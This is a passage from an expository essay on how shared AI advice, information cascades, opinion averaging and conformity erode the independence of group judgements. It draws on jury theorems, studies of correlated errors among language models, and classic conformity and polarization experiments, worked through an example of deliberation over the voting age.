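Copying the AI can make the majority less accurate well before half the group does it. If 10 people follow the AI and the other 91 judge independently, the majority is right about 96% of the time, and with 21 followers it is right about 86% of the time. But if the AI were right 99% of the time, which may be a more realistic assumption for some factual questions, the majority in a group with 51 followers would be right more often than the majority of 101 independent people. It would still be a mistake to count the followers' 51 votes as 51 separate judgements, however accurate the AI was.

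The followers needn't be a fixed bloc either. Suppose everyone copies the AI with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement. When the AI is wrong, a voter is right with probability 0.6 × (1 − π), which drops below one half once π exceeds one sixth. Then the majority in a very large group will almost certainly be wrong whenever the AI is. People who consult the AI on every question but defer to it only one time in five are past this threshold, though they might reasonably describe themselves as independent-minded.

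Karge (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026) expresses copying as a correlation, the more familiar measure of how far two people tend to be right or wrong together. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². The threshold of one sixth corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03, which a researcher with a small sample would struggle to distinguish from zero.

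In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), the economist Krishna Ladha let each pair of voters have its own correlation and restricted only the average. Condorcet's conclusion holds if that average is low enough. According to Dietrich and List, Ladha had in mind societies without free speech, where a few dominant schools of thought shape everyone's votes. His later papers showed that shared information can produce the same correlations among people who don't influence one another. His approach suits AI-mediated deliberation because an organizer may be able to measure how often participants err together without knowing why.

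### How many opinions a group really has

Statisticians have a simple way to discount opinions that overlap. If n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average opinion is about as precise as the average of this many independent opinions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 101 people and a correlation r of 0.2, the effective number is 101/21, or about 4.8, so the group carries about as much information as five independent people. Recruiting more participants barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 5, even for a million people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out this limit in an analysis of AI judges. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had reached the same general conclusion about sources whose errors are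 related.

The formula describes averages, so applying it to votes requires care. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula compares the precision of raw average errors exactly only if everyone's errors have the same variance. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) extends it to majority votes by treating a correlated group as a smaller independent one. By that approximation, if 101 people are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, the majority is right about 67% of the time.

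But the true figure depends on where the correlation comes from. By Karge's formula, a correlation of 0.2 would also arise if everyone copied an equally accurate leader about 45% of the time. The majority of 101 would then be right almost exactly when the leader was, which is 60% of the time. The group would decide no better than any one member, even though its effective number of opinions is nearly five. An organizer who suspects that a single source dominates should therefore treat the effective number as optimistic.

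### Different AI systems often make the same mistakes

If the problem is that participants share one AI, an organizer might let them consult different ones. This would help if the systems made different mistakes, and several recent studies have tested whether they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, covering 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture,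 so greater accuracy did not make the models in this study more independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, while a simulation with the same error rates but independent votes predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with an expected count of less than one if they had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

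Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 human annotators. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most people did not choose, which would overstate how similar the models' failings are. However, studies with a firmer standard of correctness found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote could not identify which model was right.

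Using models from different companies helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, error correlations averaged 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still did better than each of its members. Confidence is a poor guide to which answers to trust. In a small exploratory comparison of 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

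All these studies measured the models themselves. People who consult a model may ignore it, question it or notice its mistakes, so their errors should be less correlated than the models'. But an organizer who gives 101 participants a choice of nine AI systems has probably added the equivalent of two or three independent advisers.

### Whether deliberation must destroy independence

On a strict reading of Condorcet, people should vote without talking to each other, because discussion makes their views more alike. Some political theorists have rejected jury theorems because they don't want to give up public discussion to keep votes independent. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the independence of what people bring to a discussion is different from the independence of the votes they cast after it.

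Suppose five people each have one private clue about how 16-year-olds vote. The clues are independent, and each is right 60% of the time. If the five vote without talking, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If they instead share their clues honestly and each adopts the answer most clues support, they vote unanimously and are still right about 68% of the time. Their final votes are perfectly correlated, so together they provide no more evidence than any one of them. But talking has not made the group less accurate, and it has raised each person's own accuracy from 60% to 68%.

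Discussion can also improve on a silent vote. Suppose one of the five is the woman who has worked at polling stations, and her clue is right 80% of the time. If they vote silently, her vote counts the same as everyone else's, and the majority is right about 75% of the time. If they talk and can tell how good her evidence is, they should follow her unless all four others disagree, and they will be right about 81% of the time.

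The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discussion as changing the sources behind each vote. Before the discussion, different people draw on different sources, and afterwards everyone draws on all of them. People become more alike, but each has taken in a wider range of evidence. A group that starts out diverse therefore has more to gain from talking. The entry adds that discussion usually improves judgement but sometimes spreads misleading evidence or sets off information cascades, in which people rationally copy earlier choices and stop revealing what they know.

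An outside observer can easily misread a unanimous result. If five people who are each right 60% of the time vote independently and agree, an observer who began undecided can be about 88% confident in their answer. If the same five pool their clues before voting, the observer can be only about 68% confident. To tell which figure applies, the observer needs to know what each person thought before the discussion and where they got it from.

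An AI mediator can either pass on independent inputs or replace them. If its draft includes one participant's polling-station evidence, it shares what that participant knew with the others. If the mediator adds a claim of its own, all five participants receive the same clue, so their agreement about it counts as one piece of evidence. If they all asked the same model about young voters before writing their opinions, even their first answers might contain only one independent clue among them.

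### How rational people can come to agree

We should sometimes expect people who reason well to converge. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

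A rational person's opinion is evidence about what that person has seen. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% on whether 16-year-olds mostly copy their parents. Ann reads a weak study and moves to 60%. Ben reads a stronger, independent one and moves to 20%. When they compare figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must be. Ann's evidence favours the claim by 3 to 2 and Ben's counts against it by 4 to 1, so together they give odds of 3 to 8. Both should move to about 27%. They then agree completely, without any social pressure, because they have combined their evidence. Averaging their figures would have given 40%.

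If instead each had read a different independent study that supported the claim by 3 to 2, both would have arrived at 60%. After comparing figures, both should move to about 69%. But if they had both asked the same AI and received the same answer, they should stay at 60%, because moving to 69% would count one source twice. Rational convergence therefore depends on knowing where other people's opinions came from, which participants in an AI-mediated discussion may not be able to find out.

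In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how two people can reach such agreement. They take turns announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear, and if each could have observed only finitely many things, they agree after finitely many steps. But they may agree without having learned everything the other knows. Suppose Ann and Ben each see a different one of two tossed coins and have to say how likely it is that the coins match. Each says 50%, whatever they see. They agree immediately and have no reason to update, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they had seen. A mediator that reported only participants' ratings could leave a group in this position, and passing on their reasons might prevent that.

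Real people fall well short of Aumann's assumptions. They start from different priors, can't work out everything another person's opinion implies, and have good reason to doubt that others are perfectly rational. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a group will agree after a single discussion, but it does show that convergence after hearing other people's opinions need not be a sign of conformity.

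Aumann's theorem also applies only to probabilities. If Ann and Ben agreed on every factual claim about young voters but disagreed about the voting age because their values differ, the theorem would give them no reason to converge.

### Whether a question of values has a right answer

Jury theorems concern how likely a group is to be correct, so they apply only to questions that have correct answers, and critics doubt that moral and political questions do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theorems don't require moral facts that are independent of human beings. The standard of correctness could be one that a society had constructed for itself, provided it was in place before the group began to decide. But the standard can't depend on the decision. If the right voting age is by definition whatever the group chooses after a fair discussion, as some procedural theories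 of democracy hold, the group can't be wrong, and it makes no sense to ask how likely it is to be right.

Sometimes the only problem is that the question is ambiguous. "Should 16-year-olds vote?" could be about what would be best for the country or what the respondent wants. Participants who interpret it differently may give the same answer without agreeing about the same thing.

For questions of value, the most promising standard is probably each person's full-consideration attitude, the view she would hold with unlimited information and reflection. This is separate from what she says today and from what the group decides, so she can be wrong about her own values, which seems true to experience. Each participant has her own standard, so the approach doesn't require a single moral truth for everybody. Jury theorists have studied voters of this kind, who each try to judge what is in their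 own interest. If they are competent and independent in roughly Condorcet's sense, a majority vote can reliably find the option that is right for most of them.

When people's considered views differ, however, a unanimous vote shows that some of them have made a mistake. Suppose that 60 of 101 people would favour a lower voting age on full reflection and 41 would oppose it, and that each person has an independent 80% chance of voting in line with their considered view. The majority will favour the lower age about 92% of the time, which is the right result judged by their considered views, but on average only about 56 people will vote for it. If all 101 did, 41 of them would be voting against their own considered views. In Condorcet's original setting, by contrast, unanimity among independent voters is the strongest evidence a group can give.

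There are further objections to using the full-consideration attitude in this way. A person may not have a single such attitude, since David Sobel's argument about idealized selves suggests that she could reach different considered views by different routes. Deliberation may also change both her vote and the standard it is judged by, because a discussion can affect what she later reads, whom she trusts and what she cares about, and so the view she would eventually reach. Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude cases like this from their account of correctness, and compare them to a bank run that happens because people predicted it.

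The most serious objection is that nobody knows how often people's stated values match their full-consideration attitudes. On factual questions, we can estimate competence by checking people's past answers, but we have no such record for values, so competence could be 80%, 60% or 40%. If it is below one half, a larger group would only make the wrong result more likely. An organizer who reports that 101 people agree on a value, and cites Condorcet to show that they are probably right, has assumed that competence is above one half.

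The theorems are therefore much more useful for the factual beliefs that support a policy preference than for the values behind it. But the problem with shared sources also applies to values, because it doesn't depend on knowing how competent anyone is. If 51 people adopted a value because one AI presented it attractively, we learn little from their agreement about what each would have concluded separately, whether or not the question of value has a correct answer.

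## Models of herding and opinion averaging

A jury theorem takes the number of independent opinions in a group as given, while models of herding describe how that number shrinks. A hundred people can start with a hundred separate pieces of evidence and, a few minutes later, express opinions that reflect only one or two of them, even though nobody has lied. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that people who learn from one another's choices lose their independence even if no single outside source has influenced them all.

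### How a cascade starts

The standard model of herding comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). People decide one at a time whether to adopt something that is worth the same to all of them. Each person has a private clue about whether it is worthwhile, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues.

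The voting-age group would be in this situation if its members had to take turns saying aloud whether 16-year-olds mostly vote as their parents do. In this example, yes and no are equally likely to be true, and each person's clue is right two times in three.

The first person says whatever her clue suggests, so the second can work out what her clue was. If his own clue matches it, he gives the same answer. If the clues conflict, they cancel out and he tosses a coin. When the first two answers differ, the third person learns nothing from them and is in the same position as the first.

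When the first two people both say yes, the third should say yes even if her own clue says no. Two yes answers occur 5/9 of the time if yes is true and 2/9 of the time if it is false, so they favour yes by 5 to 2. Her contrary clue counts 2 to 1 against, which still leaves odds of 5 to 4 for yes. She would also have said yes with a supporting clue, so others learn nothing about her clue from her answer. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third and also says yes, as does everyone after that. This is an information cascade, in which the group stops learning even though each person reasons correctly from what she can see.

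The fractions come from the first two people. Both give the right answer if the first clue is right (2/3) and the second is either right too (2/3) or wrong but overruled by the coin (1/3 × 1/2):

P(correct cascade after two people) = 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/6) = 5/9

P(wrong cascade after two people) = 1/3 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 2/9

In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the two answers differ and the process starts again with the next pair. A cascade eventually forms, and it is wrong 2/7 of the time (about 29%), however many people join the line. That is only slightly better than one person relying on her own clue, who would be wrong 33% of the time. If 101 people each voted on their own clue by secret ballot, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

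An observer who hears a thousand people in a row say yes should therefore be only 71% confident that they are right. Their answers carry about as much evidence as 1.3 private clues.

Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), and illustrated it with two restaurants. A hundred people initially think restaurant A is slightly more likely to be better than restaurant B. Then 99 of them get a clue in favour of B, and one gets an equally reliable clue in favour of A. If the person with the A clue chooses first, she goes to A. The second person infers her clue, which cancels his own, so he relies on his initial belief and also goes to A. He would have gone there with either clue, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and, like everyone after, faces the same decision he did. All hundred therefore eat at A, even though 99 of them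 had a clue in favour of B.

### Telling a cascade from social pressure

People also converge because others punish dissent, because they gain by coordinating, or because they like to fit in. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that these kinds of conformity get stronger as more people join, whereas a cascade is as easy to break after a million people as after two. In the voting-age example, a single public report against the majority answer would break the cascade, even if the report were slightly less reliable than one private clue. The next person whose private clue pointed to no would then answer no.

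One suggested real-world example of a cascade comes from a village in New Mexico, where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero to 60% in two years and then fell to 3% in the next two. But the villagers gave it up because they decided it tasted worse, so their own experience of eating the corn explains the decline without a cascade.

Because herding can produce fragile agreement, an organizer can test a group's agreement by introducing a modest piece of contrary evidence. If the agreement collapses, it probably rested on little evidence. If it survives, the organizer learns less, because members would hold firm whether they had weighed many reasons or were afraid to dissent.

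### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). A die throw selected one of two urns. The first held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the second held one *a* and two *b*. Six participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and publicly guessing which urn had been selected, earning $2 if they were right. Each draw therefore indicated the correct urn two times in three. Across this design and a second one with different urns, the early draws made a cascade possible in 122 rounds, and one formed in 87 of them (71%).

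Anderson and Holt took this as strong support for the theory. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better than careful updating did. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and also found that people relied too heavily on their own signals. To be right as often as possible, participants should have abandoned their signal as soon as it was more likely wrong than right, but on average they did so only when the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1. In situations where following others paid better, most choices were mistakes.

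Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker's calculation used an estimate of the clues' reliability based on the draws that happened to occur, although the participants knew the true reliability. Using the true figures and 30,683 decisions, they found that people who should have followed others did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. People who should have trusted their own clue did so 92% of the time. The odds at which a typical participant switched fell to about 1.6 to 1. They then collected nearly 20,000 decisions in a single experiment and found almost no bias toward people's own clues.

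People seem to overweight their own clues, but probably by less than Weizsäcker thought. This costs them money but helps everyone who comes after them, because their choices reveal what their clues were. Even if people follow their own clue only to break ties, instead of tossing a coin, the long-run share of wrong cascades falls from 2/7 to 1/5.

It would be rash to rely on people overweighting their own information to prevent herding in a discussion of public policy. Laboratory participants have a clear clue and know how reliable it is, while many people discussing the voting age have never thought about it and have little information of their own to overweight. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Macy and colleagues (2019) in which supporters of the same party took opposite sides of a policy issue in different trials, depending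 on what the first few people happened to choose.

### Agreement by averaging

Cascade models assume that people calculate like statisticians. The model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974 asks much less of them. In each round, everyone replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions she listens to, usually including her own:

new opinion of person i = Σ w(i, j) × current opinion of person j

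w(i, j) is the share of her attention that person i gives to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1.

The five people discussing the voting age started at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, with an average of 4.6. If each moves halfway to the group's average, they reach 3.3, 3.8, 4.8, 5.3 and 5.8. If they do it again, they reach 3.95, 4.2, 4.7, 4.95 and 5.2. Rounded to whole numbers, those are 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the same answers the five gave after working with the mediator. In this version, each person has only found out twice where the others stood, and nobody has offered a reason or learned a fact.

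Averaging is a serious rival explanation for real data too. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) cites a series of small-group experiments in which averaging models predicted how opinions would change.

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain why repeated averaging leads to consensus. Somebody with the lowest opinion must be listening to somebody with a higher one, and somebody with the highest to somebody with a lower one, so the gap between the extremes keeps closing. This requires a chain of attention from every person to every other, and it fails if opinions cycle, as when two people swap views each round. They add that the same equation can describe people who adjust their behaviour, rather than their beliefs, to match their neighbours or escape social pressure. So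 even if averaging fits the data perfectly, a researcher can't tell from that whether participants treated one another as informed or just wanted to conform.

### Who decides where the average ends up

The final consensus is a weighted average of people's initial opinions. A person's weight, or influence, depends on how much attention others give her and how influential those others are.

Golub and Jackson ask when this consensus is accurate. They assume that the question has a true answer and that people's initial opinions scatter independently around it. As the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks toward zero. Otherwise, that person's error continues to affect the consensus however large the group becomes. A small set of people can also keep the consensus inaccurate if everyone else gives them some minimum share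 of attention, even indirectly.

An AI mediator is designed to get attention from every participant. Suppose each participant gives 10% of her attention to the mediator's text and 90% to the participants' average, while the mediator moves its text 30% of the way toward that average in each round. The mediator's starting position then makes up a quarter of the final consensus (0.1 divided by 0.1 + 0.3), whether there are five participants or five million. If the mediator never revises its text, everyone eventually reaches the mediator's position, although they cover only 19% of the distance in the first two rounds. A mediator whose first draft reflects the participants' average does not pull them toward a separate position, so its influence on the consensus depends heavily on how it writes that draft.

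Golub and Jackson note that how quickly a group reaches consensus is unrelated to its accuracy, so quick agreement doesn't show that the answer was obvious. If everyone copies one person, they all agree after a single round, whether or not that person is right.

Averaging goes wrong partly because people count the same evidence more than once. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. If the woman who worked at polling stations gives her evidence, another participant repeats it, and the mediator includes it in the draft, a listener may count it three times. If evidence of this kind is right two times in three, it justifies odds of 2 to 1, or 67% confidence. Counting it as three independent pieces of evidence raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89% confidence. Under persuasion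 bias, a person's influence therefore depends on how well connected she is as well as on how much she knows.

The model of DeMarzo and colleagues also predicts that people's views on many separate issues will line up along a single left-right scale. People who talk to each other frequently settle their differences quickly, so the remaining disagreement on every issue is between the groups that talk to each other least. An organizer could check for this pattern by surveying participants on several issues before and after the discussion. If their views on the voting age and on school funding were unrelated before and line up closely afterwards, repeated averaging is one possible reason.

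It isn't clear how common persuasion bias is. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021), participants estimated a good's value one after another, each seeing a private clue and the earlier estimates. They behaved as if they trusted their own clue too much, rather than as if they overlooked repeated information in the earlier estimates.

### Disagreement that lasts

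Pure averaging predicts that everyone will agree in the end, which is plainly false of most political arguments. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the rule so that people keep returning to the opinion they started with, a tendency that *Beyond Polarization* calls "stubbornness":

new opinion = λ × weighted average of current opinions + (1 − λ) × own first opinion

λ is a person's openness to influence. If all five have λ = 1/2 and give equal attention to everyone, they settle at 3.3, 3.8, 4.8, 5.3 and 5.8 and stay there. The spread halves and then stops falling. These are the same figures that simple averaging produced after one round, so a survey before the discussion and another straight after it might not separate the two models. A third survey after further discussion could, because simple averaging would have brought the five closer still.

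A participant may keep her first answer because she has examined it and found that it expresses what she cares about, or because she was not listening. The model assigns her the same low λ in both cases, so the remaining disagreement should not be read as a sign of reflection.

*Beyond Polarization* objects that many averaging models can't explain opinion mixing. This is true when everybody moves the same proportion of the way to the average, which leaves their rank order unchanged, but not when some people are more open than others. For example, if the average is 4.6, a person at 7 who moves three quarters of the way there finishes at 5.2, while a person at 6 who moves one quarter finishes at 5.65. They have changed places without hearing any arguments. Mixing therefore counts against uniform averaging, but an organizer needs other evidence to rule out uneven averaging.

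### Designs that block a cascade and designs that start one

The simplest protection is to have people write down their opinions before they see anyone else's. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that a group may do better if the first several people's choices stay hidden until all of them have chosen. If each person's clue is right two times in three, the majority of five people who answer separately is right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for a cascade of unlimited length. Participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure have this protection because they write their opinions before they read any draft.

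Writing down an opinion before reading the mediator's draft matters most for people who arrive without one. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the averaging model to groups in which some members have no opinion until they hear one, and finds that the consensus may reflect only a fraction of the information available. If such a person reads the mediator's draft first, it becomes her starting opinion, and whatever she might have contributed never enters the discussion. Spending an hour reading balanced material and writing down her own thoughts might give her something to add, though if everyone reads the same material, their opinions will still have a shared source.

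Once people see one another's views, it matters whether they see conclusions or reasons. In the cascade model, if clues are visible, a person who goes along with the majority still adds her clue to the common pool, and enough contrary clues will eventually turn the group around. If people see only choices, her clue stays hidden and the group can't turn around. A running count of yes and no answers is enough to start a cascade, even if no one can see who chose what, so a facilitator that announces "most of you now favour local elections first" while people are still making up their minds can start one.

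Such a summary also hides how many of the opinions it reports were formed independently. Four people may favour local elections because they reached the idea separately, or because one proposed it and three went along. An AI mediator that holds everyone's original text could report the difference, for example by telling the group that two people raised the point about parents before reading anyone else's views and that the other mentions came after the first draft. Letting people answer on a finer scale also helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee (1991) that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range. Someone who sides with the majority despite having contrary evidence may still answer 5 instead of 6, and the next person can learn from that.

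An AI prediction can start a cascade before anyone has given a judgment. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, add an AI prediction to the cascade model, with credibility labels on news stories in mind. Every user sees the same prediction and the judgments of earlier users. If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's private impression, and people know this, the first user follows the AI whatever her own impression is. Later users do the same, so no one's judgment reveals their private impression.

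A slightly more accurate AI can make a crowd less accurate. When people's private clues are right 67% of the time, everyone copies an AI that is right 68% of the time, so the crowd is also right 68% of the time. If the AI is right only 65% of the time, people can still act on their own clues, and the crowd is right about 76% of the time. Copying the AI would match that only if the AI were right about 76% of the time.

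Real users are less uniform in how much they rely on AI. When Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment on judging news, participants on average gave the AI's judgment less weight than their own impressions, but as much as the judgments of three to six other people. Most never followed the AI without other evidence, while a minority relied on it enough to start a cascade immediately. In simulations, relying too much on a weak AI did more harm than relying too little on a strong one.

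An organizer with many groups must also decide whether to send them all the same draft. If nine groups deliberate separately and each falls into its own cascade, each is right 5/7 of the time, and the majority of the nine is right about 92% of the time. If all nine start from one AI draft that is right 80% of the time and persuasive enough that every group adopts its answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Unanimity among nine groups that shared a draft would look far more impressive than a six-to-three split among nine that deliberated separately, but it would be weaker evidence.

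Lu and colleagues found in simulations that giving different people different AI signals helped keep the crowd's judgments informative. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a related conclusion with an averaging model in which an AI collects people's opinions and feeds a summary back to them. Separate summarizers, each confined to one community or topic, reliably improved what people learned, because an error on one topic didn't spread to the others. Replacing them with a single summarizer for everyone made learning worse on at least one topic. Both results require the separate sources to differ, but AI systems from different companies often make the same mistakes, so drafts that start from each group's own words are probably a better safeguard than drafts from nine different models.

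### Learning what one values

The cascade model assumes that adopting is worth the same to everybody, and Golub and Jackson assume a true value that everyone is trying to estimate. Like the jury theorems, both models are better suited to factual questions, such as how 16-year-olds vote, than to questions of value, such as whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote. When people want different things, a rational person should be slower to copy others, and the 2/7 figure no longer applies, because an answer that is wrong for one member of the group may be right for another.

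The models also keep people's preferences fixed. In a real discussion, the firmest opponent might hear about a 16-year-old who looks after a disabled parent and has no say in the benefit rules they live under. She may realize for the first time that she cares whether people have a say in rules like that, and move from 2 to 4. In an averaging model, her move would mean that she gave weight to other people's opinions. In a cascade model, the story would be a clue about which answer was already correct. Neither model can represent a change in what she counts as a good answer, and neither would distinguish her from someone who made the same move to avoid an argument. A close fit to either model is therefore weak evidence that a group merely herded.

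An average always lies within the range of the numbers that went into it, so averaging can't move anyone outside the range of the initial opinions or lead the group to an option that no one, including the mediator, brought to it. If all five had begun between 4 and 6 and finished at 7, something other than averaging would have moved them. It could have been a strong new argument, but groups also drift toward the extreme they already favoured for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the arguments.

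## Laboratory studies of conformity and group polarization

We can model how copying would affect a group, but we need experiments to find out how readily people copy. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) put male students one at a time into a group whose other members, usually seven to nine, were secretly working with the experimenter. Each person in turn said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth, with the student answering second to last. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by at least three quarters of an inch.

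Students who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority were wrong on 36.8% of the 12 trials. Of these students, 24% never made an error, while 27% went along with the group on eight or more trials. Prolonging the pressure made little difference. Another 19 students who sat through 36 such trials were wrong 37.6% of the time, and most who started out independent stayed independent.

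Nearly two thirds of the answers in Asch's experiment were correct, although people often cite it as proof that we conform. Asch objected to treating submission as the model for all social influence. His results are still worrying for anyone who relies on agreement as evidence, because students sometimes went along with the group even when they could see the right answer, and the right answer is much less obvious for a question like what the voting age should be.

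### Public compliance and private change

A student who calls out the wrong number may have come to doubt his own eyes, or he may know the group is wrong but not want to stand out. Kelman calls the second case compliance. Researchers can look for it by asking the same question in private.

In one version of Asch's conformity experiment, each of 14 students arrived "late" and wrote down his answers while the others called theirs out. The error rate fell to 12.5%. Measured against the error rate of people judging alone, the majority's effect was about two thirds smaller than when students answered aloud. None of the 14 followed the majority when it made its most extreme errors.

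The remaining errors could reflect private doubt, but the answers weren't fully private. All but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's. Participants who type ratings into an AI mediator might assume the same of the organizers, so hiding their answers from one another may not remove all the pressure to conform.

Even a fully private answer doesn't show whether someone weighed reasons. In a 1951 account of an earlier version of the experiment, Asch reported that most of the students who yielded had decided that their own perception must be wrong and the majority's right. They would presumably have given the same answer on a secret ballot. They changed their minds sincerely, but by herding, since nobody had given them any reason to see the line differently.

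Political discussions show the same gap between what people say and what they think. *The Deliberative Citizen* (Mendelberg, 2002) reviews studies of mock juries in which a small minority often gave in to the majority while still disagreeing in private. People can also change their minds without showing it in public. A persistent minority may lose the vote but lead the majority to consider more alternatives, and its influence tends to appear in private opinions on related issues. For example, if the two opponents of votes at 16 persuaded the others that schools should teach more about politics, a show of hands on the voting age would not reveal the change.

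### From the risky shift to group polarization

The students in the line experiment gained nothing by listening to the group, but in most discussions people exchange reasons. Many psychologists expected this to make groups more moderate than their members. In 1961 James Stoner, then a master's student at MIT, gave participants stories about difficult choices, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. Participants stated the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the riskier option, first alone and then as a group. Contrary to expectation, the groups generally accepted worse odds than their members had on average, a result that became known as the risky shift.

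In *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962), Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem repeated the experiment and asked each person again after the group discussion. The individuals had also become more willing to take risks. The change was still there two to six weeks later, which compliance can't easily explain. A comparison group that answered twice without any discussion didn't shift, so retesting can't explain the result either.

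Other stories produced a shift toward caution, depending on the group's initial leaning. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes American participants who became more willing to take risks after discussion and Taiwanese participants who became less willing. The Americans had leaned toward risk beforehand and the Taiwanese away from it, which was enough to explain the difference.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding to political attitudes in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969). According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, they studied 140 male secondary-school students. These French students began with a mildly favourable view of President de Gaulle and a mildly unfavourable view of Americans, and discussion strengthened both. This is group polarization, the movement of a group's average view toward the extreme it already leaned to.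 According to a research summary from the publisher EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni also claimed that polarization is likely when people care about the subject. The students matching lines had little reason to care about theirs.

The word "polarization" is misleading, because the members of a polarizing group often end up closer together. Suppose five people who all lean toward lowering the voting age to 16 start at 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale of support and finish at 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7. Their average rises from 5.8 to 6.6, which is polarization, while the standard deviation falls from about 0.75 to 0.49, which is convergence. Part of the convergence comes from the scale, since the person who started at 7 could not choose a higher number even if her support grew.

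*Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) reports that hundreds of experiments have found such shifts, including toward more lenient punishments and greater hostility to outsiders. It also gives the basic precondition, that all members start on the same side of the neutral point. The five people in the main voting-age example started at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, so this research gives no clear prediction about them.

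### More arguments, or more pressure

One explanation for polarization is that a group leaning one way will produce more arguments for that side. Each member probably knows a few that the others haven't heard, so everyone ends up with more reasons for the view they already held. A rival explanation is that people compare themselves with one another. Someone who thinks of herself as a strong supporter of young voters may discover that the rest of the group supports them at least as strongly, and raise her answer from 5 to 6 so that she still counts as a strong supporter.

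Daniel Isenberg pooled tests of both explanations in *Group Polarization* (1986), a meta-analysis of work published between 1974 and 1982. The average correlation with polarization was about 0.75 for exposure to arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He concluded that both contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

Mendelberg calls comparisons of these effect sizes fragile. The sizes depend partly on how strongly each experiment applied its treatment. Giving people a page of one-sided arguments is a stronger treatment than just mentioning the group's average, so a larger effect from arguments needn't mean that they matter more in ordinary discussion. We can be more confident that arguments and social comparison both play a role. People still shift when they learn one another's positions without hearing any arguments,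 so arguments can't be the cause in those cases. They also shift when they have little opportunity to compare positions, and social comparison can't explain much of that.

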